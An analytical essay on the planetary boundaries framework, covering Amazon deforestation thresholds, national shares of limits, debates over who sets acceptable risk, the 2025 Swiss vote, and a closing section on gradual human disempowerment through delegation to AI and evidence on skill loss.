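The Amazon forest produces part of its own rain, up to half in some places. Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves, and the wind carries the moisture to other parts of the forest, where it falls as rain. Clearing trees can therefore dry out forest hundreds of kilometers downwind.

In *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold*, Wunderling, Sakschewski and colleagues (2026) modeled what happens when warming and clearing weaken this process together. They divided the basin into cells a little over 100 kilometers across, each either forested or treeless. A cell lost its forest if its yearly rainfall became too low, or its dry season too severe, for trees adapted to its past climate. It then released less moisture, which could cause cells downwind to lose their forest too. A separate climate model supplied the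 rainfall and winds for several emission scenarios.

They ran the model first with no clearing and then with a severe scenario in which people had cleared 18% of the forest by 2020 and nearly 35% by 2050.

| Result | Without clearing | With clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Warming at which large-scale loss begins | 3.7–4.0°C | 1.5–1.9°C |
| Forest cleared at that point | None counted | 22–28% |
| Area that changes state | Up to about a third | 62–77% |
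| Share of changes caused by drying that spread from other cells | 87.5% | 99% |

The two thresholds are for different events. Without clearing, even 4°C of warming put only about a third of the forest at risk, while the lower threshold was for the loss of most of it. The newsletter from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research treats the two outcomes as alike, which understates the effect of clearing. But Wunderling and colleagues give 62% and 77% as results for the end of the century, by which time people in the scenario had cleared nearly 35% of the forest, so the area lost right at the threshold may be smaller.

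These figures describe the forest's eventual state, and the full change could take anywhere from decades to a few centuries. The study depends on one climate model for its rainfall and winds, represents fire only indirectly, and simplifies how trees adapt to drought. The exact temperatures are therefore less reliable than the finding that clearing lowers the threshold. Smaller-scale research is consistent with that finding. *Deforestation lessens Amazon rainfall, and climate change hastens that process*, from the American Geophysical Union, reports on simulations of the southern Amazon. Under the climate of 2005 to 2014, rainfall in an area 90 kilometers by 90 began to decline once 50% of the land was bare. With the warming of a low-emissions future, the decline began at 45%.

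The Amazon study offers some independent support for the 85% boundary for tropical forest. Its simulations showed no large-scale loss when clearing stayed near 15%, but such loss began at 22%. According to the newsletter, the present loss is 17 to 18%, only four or five percentage points below that level.

That margin depends on where people clear forest. Moisture enters the basin from the Atlantic and moves west, so losing trees in the east reduces rain over the most forest. In the scenario, clearing began in the south and east, where most of it now takes place. Clearing the same percentage in the far west would probably do less damage downwind. So even a limit for the Amazon alone averages over places where clearing does different amounts of damage.

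The safe limit for one process depends on the state of the others. The Amazon results suggest that a planet at the edge of two limits is not safe, even if it would be safe at the edge of either one alone. A forest that could survive 2°C of warming with its trees intact, or the loss of a quarter of them in a cool climate, may not survive both.

Richardson and colleagues found a related effect for the whole planet in simulations with CO2 at 450 ppm. The land absorbed carbon overall if forests stayed at their boundary, and released it if clearing continued. Pushing deforestation into the high-risk zone released an additional 211 billion tonnes of carbon over almost 800 years. If it all stayed in the air, this carbon would raise CO2 by about 100 ppm, roughly the gap between the climate boundary and its high-risk line. The simulations held CO2 fixed, so they left out the extra warming this carbon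 would cause.

Returning to safety on one boundary can also make another worse. Aerosols cool the planet by 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square meter, according to Richardson and colleagues. Without them, the total human forcing of 2.91 in the 2023 revision would have been roughly 3.5 to 4.5. Dirty air is still worth cleaning up because it kills millions of people a year, but a government that does so needs to cut greenhouse gases faster to keep warming the same.

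Nobody can yet say how much stricter the forest limits should be now that people have crossed the climate boundary. Richardson and colleagues call measuring these interactions between boundaries a major challenge, and no existing model fully includes all of them.

### Dividing a limit into shares

Governments make most environmental rules for single countries, so a global limit is of little use to them until someone divides it up. The simplest method is to give everyone the same amount. For nitrogen, with 8.2 billion people, the calculation is:

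62 billion kg / 8.2 billion people ≈ 7.6 kg per person per year

People now add 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, an average of about 20 kg each. An equal share of the limit shrinks as the population grows, to 6.2 kg each with 10 billion people. A diet with 60 grams of protein a day contains about 3.5 kg of nitrogen a year, so that share would leave room for some losses between the field and the plate, but much less than farms and food companies now allow.

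Other rules for dividing the limit give very different results. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. Farmers in the first add 40 kg of nitrogen per person, and farmers in the second, where the soil is poor, add 5 kg. The limit allows the two countries together an average of 7.6 kg per person.

| Rule | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | 40 kg | 5 kg |
| Equal shares | 7.6 kg (cut of 81%) | 7.6 kg (rise of 51%) |
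| In proportion to past use | 13.4 kg (cut of 66%) | 1.7 kg (cut of 66%) |
| By need, if the second country needs 10 kg to feed itself | 5.1 kg (cut of 87%) | 10 kg (rise of 100%) |

Shares based on past use are the easiest for heavy users to accept, because they take account of existing farms and factories. But they reward the countries that did most to exceed the limit, and in this example they take fertilizer from farmers who have too little. Past use can also be a reason to reduce a country's share. CO2 accumulates in the air, so a country that has emitted a lot has arguably used up much of its share already.

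Equal shares treat people alike but ignore differences in soil, climate and crops. Shares by need fit the purpose of fertilizer best, but someone has to decide what counts as a need, and every government has a reason to exaggerate its own. The 2015 revision of the planetary boundaries said that the framework gives no guidance on fairness and was not designed to be divided among nations.

People are already applying global limits to individual countries, despite regional differences. The Potsdam institute's newsletter describes a project by Concito, a Danish think tank, to work out what the boundaries mean for policy in Denmark. Denmark has about 6 million people, so its equal share of the nitrogen limit would be around 45,000 tonnes a year. But Danish farms export much of their pork, so if Denmark has to account for all the nitrogen on its fields, its share must also cover food eaten abroad.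 If people instead account for what they eat, part of that nitrogen moves to the importing countries, and Denmark has to count the nitrogen used to produce its own imported food and animal feed.

Forests show how badly a global limit can fit a single country. They cover roughly 15% of Denmark, most of which was once wooded. To meet the 50% limit for temperate forest on its own territory, Denmark would have to more than triple its forests, mostly on farmland. Other countries might then clear land, possibly in the tropics, where the climate effect would be larger, to grow the food Denmark no longer produced.

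For CO2, a country that keeps to its share has done its part wherever it emits. A country can keep to its nitrogen share and still kill the fish in a lake by spreading too much fertilizer in one valley. It therefore needs a local check as well:

allowed nitrogen = the smaller of (share of the global limit, amount that local waters can take)

If Danish rivers and coasts could safely take the runoff from only 30,000 tonnes, a share of 45,000 would be too high. A thinly populated country with large, nutrient-poor farmland might have waters that could take more than its share allows. Whether it should still keep to that share depends on how much harm nitrogen does far from the fields. It does some harm there because part of it turns into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Richardson and colleagues describe the global limit as a "valve" on new nitrogen entering the environment. But the 62 million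 tonnes came from a water-quality standard, and for water pollution, a limit for each river basin would be a better guide than a share of the world total.

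## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Rockström and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a boundary's position depends on how much risk the global community is willing to take. The 29 researchers made that choice themselves, putting each boundary at the cautious end of its range. They did not systematically consult governments or civil society, although the limits could have large consequences for both. Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, note that almost all of the 29 were natural scientists and that none came from the global South.

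### Can a boundary be both a choice and a finding?

In their 2024 review, Rockström and colleagues described the boundaries as set "purely on biophysical grounds". This is compatible with the 2009 statement if people first choose a rule for how cautious to be. Once they agree to put every boundary where risk starts to rise, researchers can look for that point using only evidence about the planet. Similarly, a food inspector can test milk without deciding how much risk is acceptable once a law has set the permitted number of bacteria.

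But the rule itself isn't biophysical. The researchers, who both chose the rule and applied it, say in the same review that they relied on the precautionary principle, which is advice about how to act when knowledge is incomplete. No measurement could establish that principle, or that people should not risk losing Holocene conditions, or what chance α of crossing a threshold they should accept.

The 2009 account made a boundary's position depend partly on how well societies could cope with the damage, so better sea walls could justify a looser limit. This conflicts with the 2024 review, which excludes human needs and feasibility, so the researchers seem to have dropped the criterion. It may never have made much difference, since the published limits don't seem to depend on any estimate of how well societies would cope.

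In *How defining planetary boundaries can transform our approach to growth* (2011), republished by the website Resilience, three of the framework's proponents, Steffen, Rockström and Costanza, called the position of a boundary a normative judgment, "largely based on human perceptions of risk". But they also described the planet's limits as "nonnegotiable". That word fairly describes a physical threshold, such as one for an ice sheet, but not the 350 ppm boundary, whose position is a judgment about risk. A reader could easily think it describes both.

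### Do the boundaries give scientists too much power?

The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the boundaries let scientists present political demands as facts. His 2013 post *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, relies heavily on a passage from the 2011 article. Steffen, Rockström and Costanza wrote there that a "global referee", an institution with authority above individual countries, would eventually have to make sure everyone respected the boundaries.

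Pielke also uses the example of energy, which people in the poorest countries need much more of. In the short term, some of it would probably come from fossil fuels. According to Pielke, advocates of the boundaries wanted to judge progress on energy by CO2 emissions, not by how many people gained access to it. That choice may be defensible, but it puts the climate ahead of electricity for the poor, and evidence about ice sheets can't show that this is the right priority.

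"Power grab" is too strong a term, though. Pickering and Persson (2019), in *Democratising planetary boundaries*, point out that countries could still decide whether to appoint a referee, and on what terms. The experts also gained little formal power. Planetary boundaries appeared in several drafts of United Nations decisions, but governments left them out of the final text of the 2012 Rio+20 summit and the 2015 Sustainable Development Goals. Biermann and Kim think that governments, especially those of poorer countries, would not accept ranking the boundaries above goals such as ending hunger.

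Jessica Weinkle makes a similar charge in the *Breakthrough Journal*, arguing that the framework hides its authors' values behind a "façade of technical exercise" and has spread through institutions that voters don't directly control. Weinkle's main example is the Network for Greening the Financial System, a coalition of central banks. The network took the names of some of its scenarios from a 2018 article by the framework's authors, and researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research helped build them. Central banks use such scenarios to test whether banks could withstand a crisis.

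This shows that the framework has influenced how some financial institutions think about risk, but not that any bank has to keep to 350 ppm or to the nitrogen limit. Weinkle's other main argument, that the framework descends from ideas that once encouraged forced sterilization, is weaker. That history is ugly, but it doesn't affect how much CO2 an ice sheet can survive.

The geographer Noel Castree makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Rockström has argued for a more equal world order as well as for planetary limits. Castree replies that the argument for equality is a criticism of present inequality based on values, and does not follow from the research on boundaries. Rockström and his two co-authors had said much the same in the 2011 article, where they wrote that a "fortress world" with huge differences in wealth could stay within every boundary just as well as an egalitarian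 one.

### Should experts warn or decide?

Biermann and Kim worry more about what happens when a policy target becomes a boundary than about scientists' motives. Suppose a government wants to limit how much waste factories release into a lake. If officials treat the limit as a target, they can weigh cleaner water against jobs, and voters can replace them if they choose badly. But if officials treat it as a natural boundary, only experts can say where it is, and officials are left to enforce it.

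This matters little for ozone, because few people ever objected to restoring the ozone layer, but much more for land and water, where a limit can affect who gets to farm. For example, requiring that 75% of the world's original forest remain puts most of the burden on countries that still have forests. Many European countries cleared theirs centuries ago and grew rich partly on the farmland. The earlier limit on cropland was controversial too, so neither variable was neutral. Biermann and Kim conclude that scientists should study tipping points, but governments should set global targets through political processes in which poorer countries have a fair say.

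Pickering and Persson want to keep the experts' limits but treat them as warnings. Persson was one of the 29 people who wrote the 2009 paper, so this is partly a defense of the limits by someone who helped set them. They compare a planetary boundary to a warning sign above a waterfall. Whoever puts up the sign has to know the river and judge how close is too close, but people in boats can still ignore it.

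Pickering and Persson take their model from air pollution policy, where scientists estimate a "critical load", roughly the most pollution an ecosystem can take without damage. Governments then negotiate a "target load", which may be stricter or looser because it accounts for cost and politics. The two propose the same division for the planet, in which experts would publish boundaries and governments would agree on "planetary targets".

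Climate change already works roughly this way. The boundary of 350 ppm corresponds to about 1°C of warming. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments chose to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The two limits don't have to match, and the gap between them shows how much extra risk governments were prepared to accept. If scientists had quietly moved their limit to 2°C to make it more acceptable, nobody could see that gap.

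For this to work, experts have to be open about their criteria. Pickering and Persson think the 2009 paper did this fairly well, since it was explicit about taking a cautious approach and using the Holocene as its baseline. They also want citizens and officials to question those criteria, through public deliberation and surveys of how people see the risks. Evidence about what is possible in particular places should then influence both the boundaries and the targets.

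It is much less clear how billions of people could deliberate about aragonite saturation or disturbed streamflow. Pickering and Persson call their model only an initial step and don't claim that it guarantees legitimacy. The model also depends on people understanding the boundaries as advice. A headline that seven of nine boundaries have been crossed sounds more like a verdict than a warning from researchers about risks they consider too high.

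Brand, Muraca and colleagues (2021), in *From planetary to societal boundaries*, want societies to set limits on themselves. They agree with Rockström's team that the planet is in danger, and they praise the framework for drawing attention to more than climate change. But they think it treats humanity as a single actor and barely explains why people cross the boundaries. They argue that people cross them because capitalist economies have to keep growing. Their "societal boundaries" would be democratically agreed rules covering poverty, inequality and exploitation as well as damage to nature.

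They also argue that people are not equally able to take risks. A community that can move, change its crops or build defenses can tolerate more warming than one that can't. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who argues that settlers left many Native American tribes far less able to adapt by taking their land and forcing them to move. If so, asking how much risk "humanity" will accept hides that some people can bear almost no more.

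Brand and colleagues concede that a society might not vote to limit itself. Their best evidence that communities sometimes do is a survey of 649 conflicts over energy projects, in which local resistance had stopped, suspended or delayed more than a quarter of the projects. But the survey included low-carbon projects as well as fossil fuel ones, so some of these local limits may have made it harder to cut emissions.

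A vote can't change where a threshold lies either. A society can legitimately decide to accept a one-in-three chance of losing an ice sheet, but if the ice sheet is lost, the sea will rise by the same amount however the decision was made. That is a good reason to want independent experts who will issue warnings nobody asked for, but not a reason to let them make the decision.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

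A world could respect all nine planetary boundaries while a billion people went hungry. In 2012, Kate Raworth, then at the charity Oxfam, tried to address this problem with a doughnut-shaped diagram. The outer edge is an ecological ceiling formed by the planetary boundaries. The inner edge is a social foundation of basic needs, such as housing and education. People in the hole lack necessities, and people beyond the outer edge put too much pressure on the planet. Raworth called the ring between the edges the "safe and just space".

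Nitrogen illustrates how the two edges interact. An equal share of the global limit is about 7.6 kg per person a year, and an adequate diet contains about 3.5 kg. If half of all nitrogen is lost between the field and the plate, feeding one person takes 7 kg, which is just within the limit. If two thirds is lost, it takes 10.5 kg, which is more than the limit allows. These figures leave out nitrogen from natural sources, which would reduce the amount needed. The space for a decent life within the limits therefore depends on how efficiently people farm and eat.

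Countries have not yet reached that space. Biermann and Kim cite a 2018 study by O'Neill and colleagues, which found no country that met its citizens' basic needs at a level of resource use the whole world could sustain.

The doughnut makes it harder to ignore poverty when discussing planetary limits, but it doesn't settle who sets them. Raworth took the ceiling from Rockström's team, so every dispute about those numbers also applies to the doughnut. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the foundation and how much of each thing is enough. If a country can't yet meet basic needs without crossing the ceiling, the diagram alone can't determine which should take priority.

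### Safe for the planet, or for people?

The Earth Commission, which Rockström co-leads, tried a different solution in 2023. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, it set one group of limits to keep the planet stable and another to protect people from significant harm. For climate change, the "safe" limit is 1.5°C of warming, and the "just" limit is 1°C or less.

The difference comes from what counts as failure. The commission estimated that at 1°C of warming, tens of millions of people already faced dangerously high wet-bulb temperatures, a measure of combined heat and humidity that, when too high, means sweat no longer cools the body. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million people could face average temperatures that nobody has lived with before, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea-level rise. The planet as a whole might still be fairly stable at that point, but the commission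 concluded that the warming would do too much harm to too many people, most of them already poor or vulnerable.

The table compares the climate limits that different groups have set:

| Limit | Who set it | Question behind it | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary boundary | Rockström's team | Where does the risk of losing a Holocene-like planet start to rise? | About 1°C (350 ppm of CO2) |
| Safe limit | Earth Commission | How much warming can the planet take and stay stable? | 1.5°C |
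| Just limit | Earth Commission | How much warming would spare tens of millions of people significant harm? | 1°C or less |
| Paris Agreement | Governments | What could almost every country agree to? | Well below 2°C, aiming for 1.5°C |

All three groups had access to much the same climate science. Whether people have crossed the limit can depend on which question a group asks. The 2024 review put warming at 1.2°C, which was within the commission's safe limit but past its just limit.

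The planetary boundary and the commission's safe limit differ by about half a degree, although both are meant to keep the planet stable and Rockström helped set both. The planetary boundary marks where risk begins to rise, while the commission seems to accept more risk before it calls a level unsafe. Even scientists who work together can therefore choose different numbers for what is "safe".

The just limit is also less precise than it looks. The commission wanted to avoid exposing tens of millions of people to significant harm, but by its own figures, 1°C of warming had already exposed that many. The limit would have to be lower to achieve that aim, so "1°C" is probably a convenient round number. People exposed to harm aren't always injured, because cooling, sea walls and help with moving can protect many of them. 1.5°C might be much less unjust in a world that paid for these protections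 than in one that didn't. Very fast cuts in emissions could also hurt poor people if poor people had to make most of the cuts.

The same distinction between the planet and its people applies to air pollution. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* explains that the planet may tolerate more of it than people can. Airborne particles are within their global boundary, which was set to protect rainfall patterns rather than human health, yet dirty air kills millions of people a year.

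The commission asked who would be harmed, which Rockström's team had mostly left out, but scientists still decided how much harm was too much. Biermann and Kim raised this problem in 2020, before the commission published its limits. About a third of the commission's members were based in developing countries, a larger share than on Rockström's team in 2009. But the United Nations had given the commission no mandate, and it had no formal link to the treaty conferences where those countries have a vote.

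### The ozone treaty

Protecting the ozone layer has been governments' greatest success in managing a planetary process. They adopted a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Biermann and Kim credit the two treaties with almost completely ending the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. They think the 2009 ozone boundary added little.

The ozone treaty worked much like the model that Pickering and Persson later proposed. Scientists warned of the danger, but governments negotiated the limits and revised them as the evidence improved. The 1987 text only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, governments tightened this to a full phase-out. Developing countries got ten extra years, and richer countries set up a fund to help them with the costs. The negotiations thus covered questions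 of fairness that the planetary boundaries leave open.

Ozone was an easier problem than most of the others, though. A small number of companies made the harmful gases, substitutes soon became available, and few people depended on the gases for their living. Farmers can't replace nitrogen in the same way. So we can't infer much from the treaty about whether governments would act on expert warnings when the cost is much higher.

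The 2°C climate target is a more direct example of experts' limits entering politics. The German government's advisory council on global change proposed it as a "guard rail" in the 1990s, and governments adopted it in Paris in 2015. Low-lying island states saw 2°C as a threat to their survival, and governments went beyond the experts' proposal by including the stricter aim of 1.5°C in the agreement.

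### The Swiss vote of 2025

On February 9, 2025, Swiss citizens voted on whether to write planetary limits into their constitution. The youth wing of the Green Party had collected the signatures for the proposal, "For a responsible economy within our planet's limits". According to the federal government's *Environmental Responsibility Initiative* page, the country would have had ten years to bring the environmental impact of its consumption within planetary boundaries, "measured by Switzerland's share of the world population". Switzerland has about 9 million people, so its share would have been roughly 0.11% of each global limit.

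Le News (2025) reports that 69.84% of voters rejected the proposal and that no canton had a majority in favor. The closest was Basel-City, where 54.66% voted no. A few towns supported it, including Lausanne, Neuchâtel and Biel/Bienne. Turnout was about 38%, so about 11% of eligible voters voted yes and 27% voted no.

The main argument against it was cost. Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject green overhaul of economy* cites a Greenpeace Switzerland estimate that the average resident's carbon footprint would have had to fall by more than 90%. The government warned that people would have to give up much of their standard of living, and that companies and jobs might move abroad. One member of parliament said that Switzerland would end up as poor as Afghanistan or Haiti. Supporters wanted "socially acceptable" measures but left the details to parliament.

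Voters had to answer several questions with a single yes or no: whether the limits were right, whether each country should get an equal share per person, whether ten years was enough time, and whether to trust parliament with measures that nobody had described. Someone who accepted every boundary could still have voted no because of the deadline, so the result does not necessarily mean that voters rejected planetary boundaries. Politicians on both sides said afterward that voters cared about the environment but did not want to protect it in this way, and the Swiss had approved new climate and electricity laws in earlier votes.

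Voters may also have misunderstood what the limits were. Swissinfo described planetary boundaries as thresholds beyond which nature can no longer regenerate itself, which confuses a boundary with a point of no return. Voters would have needed to know the difference to decide how much risk to accept.

If voters should have the final say on risk, the Swiss vote was legitimate, and voters were free to ignore the warning. But they were also deciding for other people. Biermann and Kim cite research by Dao and colleagues finding that about half of the environmental impact of Swiss consumption occurs abroad. Pickering and Persson draw on a theory of democracy in which everyone exposed to an ecological risk should be able to take part in the decision or be represented in it. By that standard, the vote left out most of the people with a stake in it, including everyone not yet born.

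Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the founder of the Potsdam institute and a co-author of the 2009 paper, once suggested giving 10% of the seats in parliament to representatives of future generations. This would give later generations some influence but do nothing for people in other countries. The representatives would also have to guess how much risk future people would want today's voters to take on their behalf.

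## Does delegation to AI have a reference state and a danger level?

Ice cores show how much CO2 the air held throughout the Holocene, but no such record exists of how much control people have had over their societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a Holocene argument for AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems needed human work and consent, and that AI may remove that need.

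### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because none of the systems can run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this influence may matter more.

Companies pay wages because they need workers. The workers spend their wages, so companies make what people want. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed around 60% of the economy for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep the support of some people. Cultures need people to pass them on, and beliefs that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them.

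AI could weaken each of these ties without anyone intending it. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, which then have to do the same. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its tax from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that allow still more automation. No AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone for this to happen. People might even be richer than now while having almost no say in how society develops. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

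The argument has nearly the same steps as the one for the Holocene:

1. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people, so nobody knows whether they would serve people without that need.
2. People depend on these systems to serve them.
3. People should not risk conditions they depend on when they don't know whether they could live with the alternatives.
4. So people should not let these systems stop needing them, at least until they have another way to keep their influence.

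The need for human work corresponds to the stable Holocene climate. Kulveit and colleagues write that this background condition is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence". The rule against taking the risk is again a value judgment, so the history of labor markets cannot prove it.

But the evidence is weaker than for the Holocene. Climate scientists can compare the Holocene with an ice age. For delegation to AI, the best comparison is with "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments become more independent of the public. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. So even when the economy no longer depends on people,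 existing institutions may protect them for some time.

Being needed hasn't always protected people. Slave plantations depended completely on human labor, and their owners got it by force. Work gives people influence only if they can refuse to do it. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit attributes "most of the reason" that civilization serves people to their usefulness. Nobody has measured how much is due to usefulness and how much to laws, elections and ordinary concern for others. If these other factors matter more than Kulveit thinks, AI would put less at risk.

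### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest for them. Davidson expects extreme concentration of power in a few people to be much more likely than everyone losing power. The few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to stay in charge. Davidson thinks all of humanity could lose power even if AI systems did what people intended, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

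Kulveit and some co-authors replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that it matters more once wages are gone. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. They added that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although he has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, overthrow and an execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing its power, but it's poor evidence that this happens quietly.

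*Gradual Disempowerment* prompted a similar dispute. One skeptic asked for a concrete story in which every step was plausible and shareholders, politicians and dictators all ended up powerless. A co-author was sympathetic to much of the criticism but could still picture serious disempowerment.

This disagreement affects what a baseline would have to measure. If it measured only humans' total influence relative to machines', a world in which 100 people commanded everything could score as well as today's. The global forest average hides regional losses in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a 0-to-1 scale for human agency, but acknowledges that the scale doesn't determine how influence is divided among people, and that choosing which kinds of influence to count is partly a normative judgment.

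Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, which is that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and shifts in public mood. This is a bit unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and cultural resistance but expect competition to weaken them. The objection still has merit, because societies may absorb some of the pressure from AI, much as land and oceans absorb part of the CO2 people emit. Jedlička offers historical analogies for this but doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be.

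Davidson also doubts that delegation is bad in itself. If an AI system were more competent and better motivated than the officials it replaced, refusing to delegate to it could be a mistake. Critics of the Holocene baseline made much the same point about fertilizer and farmland.

### Which past could be the baseline?

Kulveit and colleagues say that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points". To be as useful as the Holocene, a past period would need fairly steady conditions, a way to measure them, and a reason to think they are worth keeping.

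| Candidate | Was it stable? | Can anyone measure it? | Is it worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before capable chatbots | Unclear, one year is only a snapshot | Fairly well, through surveys, wages and tests of skill | Today's institutions suit it, but nobody chose it as an ideal |
| Around 1940, before electronic computers | No | Poorly | Hardly, since much of the world had little say in its own government |
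| Mass democracy, roughly since 1920 | No, voting rights spread but sometimes vanished | Voting rights well, real influence poorly | Yes, for anyone who values democracy |

The year 2022 is the easiest baseline to measure, but software already recommended products, traded shares and managed deliveries by then, and all of that delegation would count as zero. A single year also has no range of natural variation, so researchers couldn't derive a limit from it as they did for freshwater. The best argument for 2022 is that today's laws, schools and workplaces developed around roughly that amount of automation, just as ports were built for today's sea level.

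Before electronic computers, people made almost every decision themselves, so that period offers a clear baseline of almost no delegation to machines. But this did not mean that ordinary people controlled their own lives. In 1940, colonial governments ruled much of Africa and Asia, and most Black citizens in the American South could not vote. Using this baseline would also mean treating pocket calculators and satellite navigation as departures from safety.

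The democratic period has a stronger case for being kept, but it was never steady. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, and German voters lost their power within months in 1933. Historians can count who had the vote, but how much influence those votes had is a matter of judgment. Choosing this period also reverses the order of the Holocene argument. Rockström and colleagues described a past state and then argued for staying near it, whereas someone who picks the democratic decades has already decided that democracy is good.

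The share of income that goes to labor measures what people earn from work, which is only one source of control. It looks more like a Holocene record because it has stayed near 60% for so long. But it barely moved over the same century in which American women won the vote and legal segregation ended, and both greatly changed who had influence.

There is no good baseline for human control as a whole, but the planetary boundaries framework already sets one limit without a baseline, the testing rule for novel entities. For a single task, researchers can measure a baseline by recording how well people did the task just before AI arrived.

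### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared how doctors performed without this help before and after their clinics introduced it.

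*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that covered 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland and counted only procedures done without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. That is about six fewer patients in every 100, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

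The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the season, a different mix of patients or some other change could explain part of the fall. The review calls the result an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

A larger Norwegian trial looked at what happened after AI was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

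| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Both studies could be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their performance in others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once AI is withdrawn.

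But the Norwegian trial is a weak test of recovery. AI didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it enough to have anything to recover from. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Shorter experiments give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help on 12 problems solved more than a control group. When they lost that help for the last three problems, they solved fewer than the control group and gave up more often. More people had dropped out of the control group, which may have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers designed a second experiment to address this. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity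 gaps?* (2026), another randomized experiment, found no sign that using AI on a task hurt people's answers to later questions about it. Participants with less education even did slightly better.

The kind of help probably explains some of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practiced math with AI. Unrestricted help lowered their scores when they later worked without AI, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. The overview concludes that these experiments don't establish lasting skill loss.

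The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people's performance with AI is a poor guide to how they will do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so this doesn't show that AI caused the gap. But their results with AI were still an overestimate of what they could do alone.

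All these studies could miss a slower kind of loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in training for tasks that AI seems likely to take over. A profession could then lose a skill even if none of its members did, because the people who had it would retire and nobody would be trained to replace them. A study that takes AI away from experienced doctors for a few months can't measure this.

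### Is there a tipping point?

A decline in skill doesn't imply a threshold. Skill could fall a little with each extra task people hand over to AI and recover when they take the tasks back. A tipping point would need some feedback that makes the decline continue by itself.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a model with such a feedback. People practice on the tasks they keep and get rusty on the ones they delegate. They also delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. In simplified notation:

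change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f × d × s]

change in delegation = k × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here s is the person's skill and a is the AI's (both from 0 to 1), d is the share of tasks delegated, f is the strength of forgetting, and k is how quickly people change their habits. In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. In the second, delegation grows if the person makes larger errors than the AI.

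Suppose that the person and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5, and that f is 2. The tipping point is then at a delegated share of one third. The table compares two people on either side of it:

| Share delegated at the start | Final skill if the share stays fixed | Final skill if the person adjusts the share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0 |

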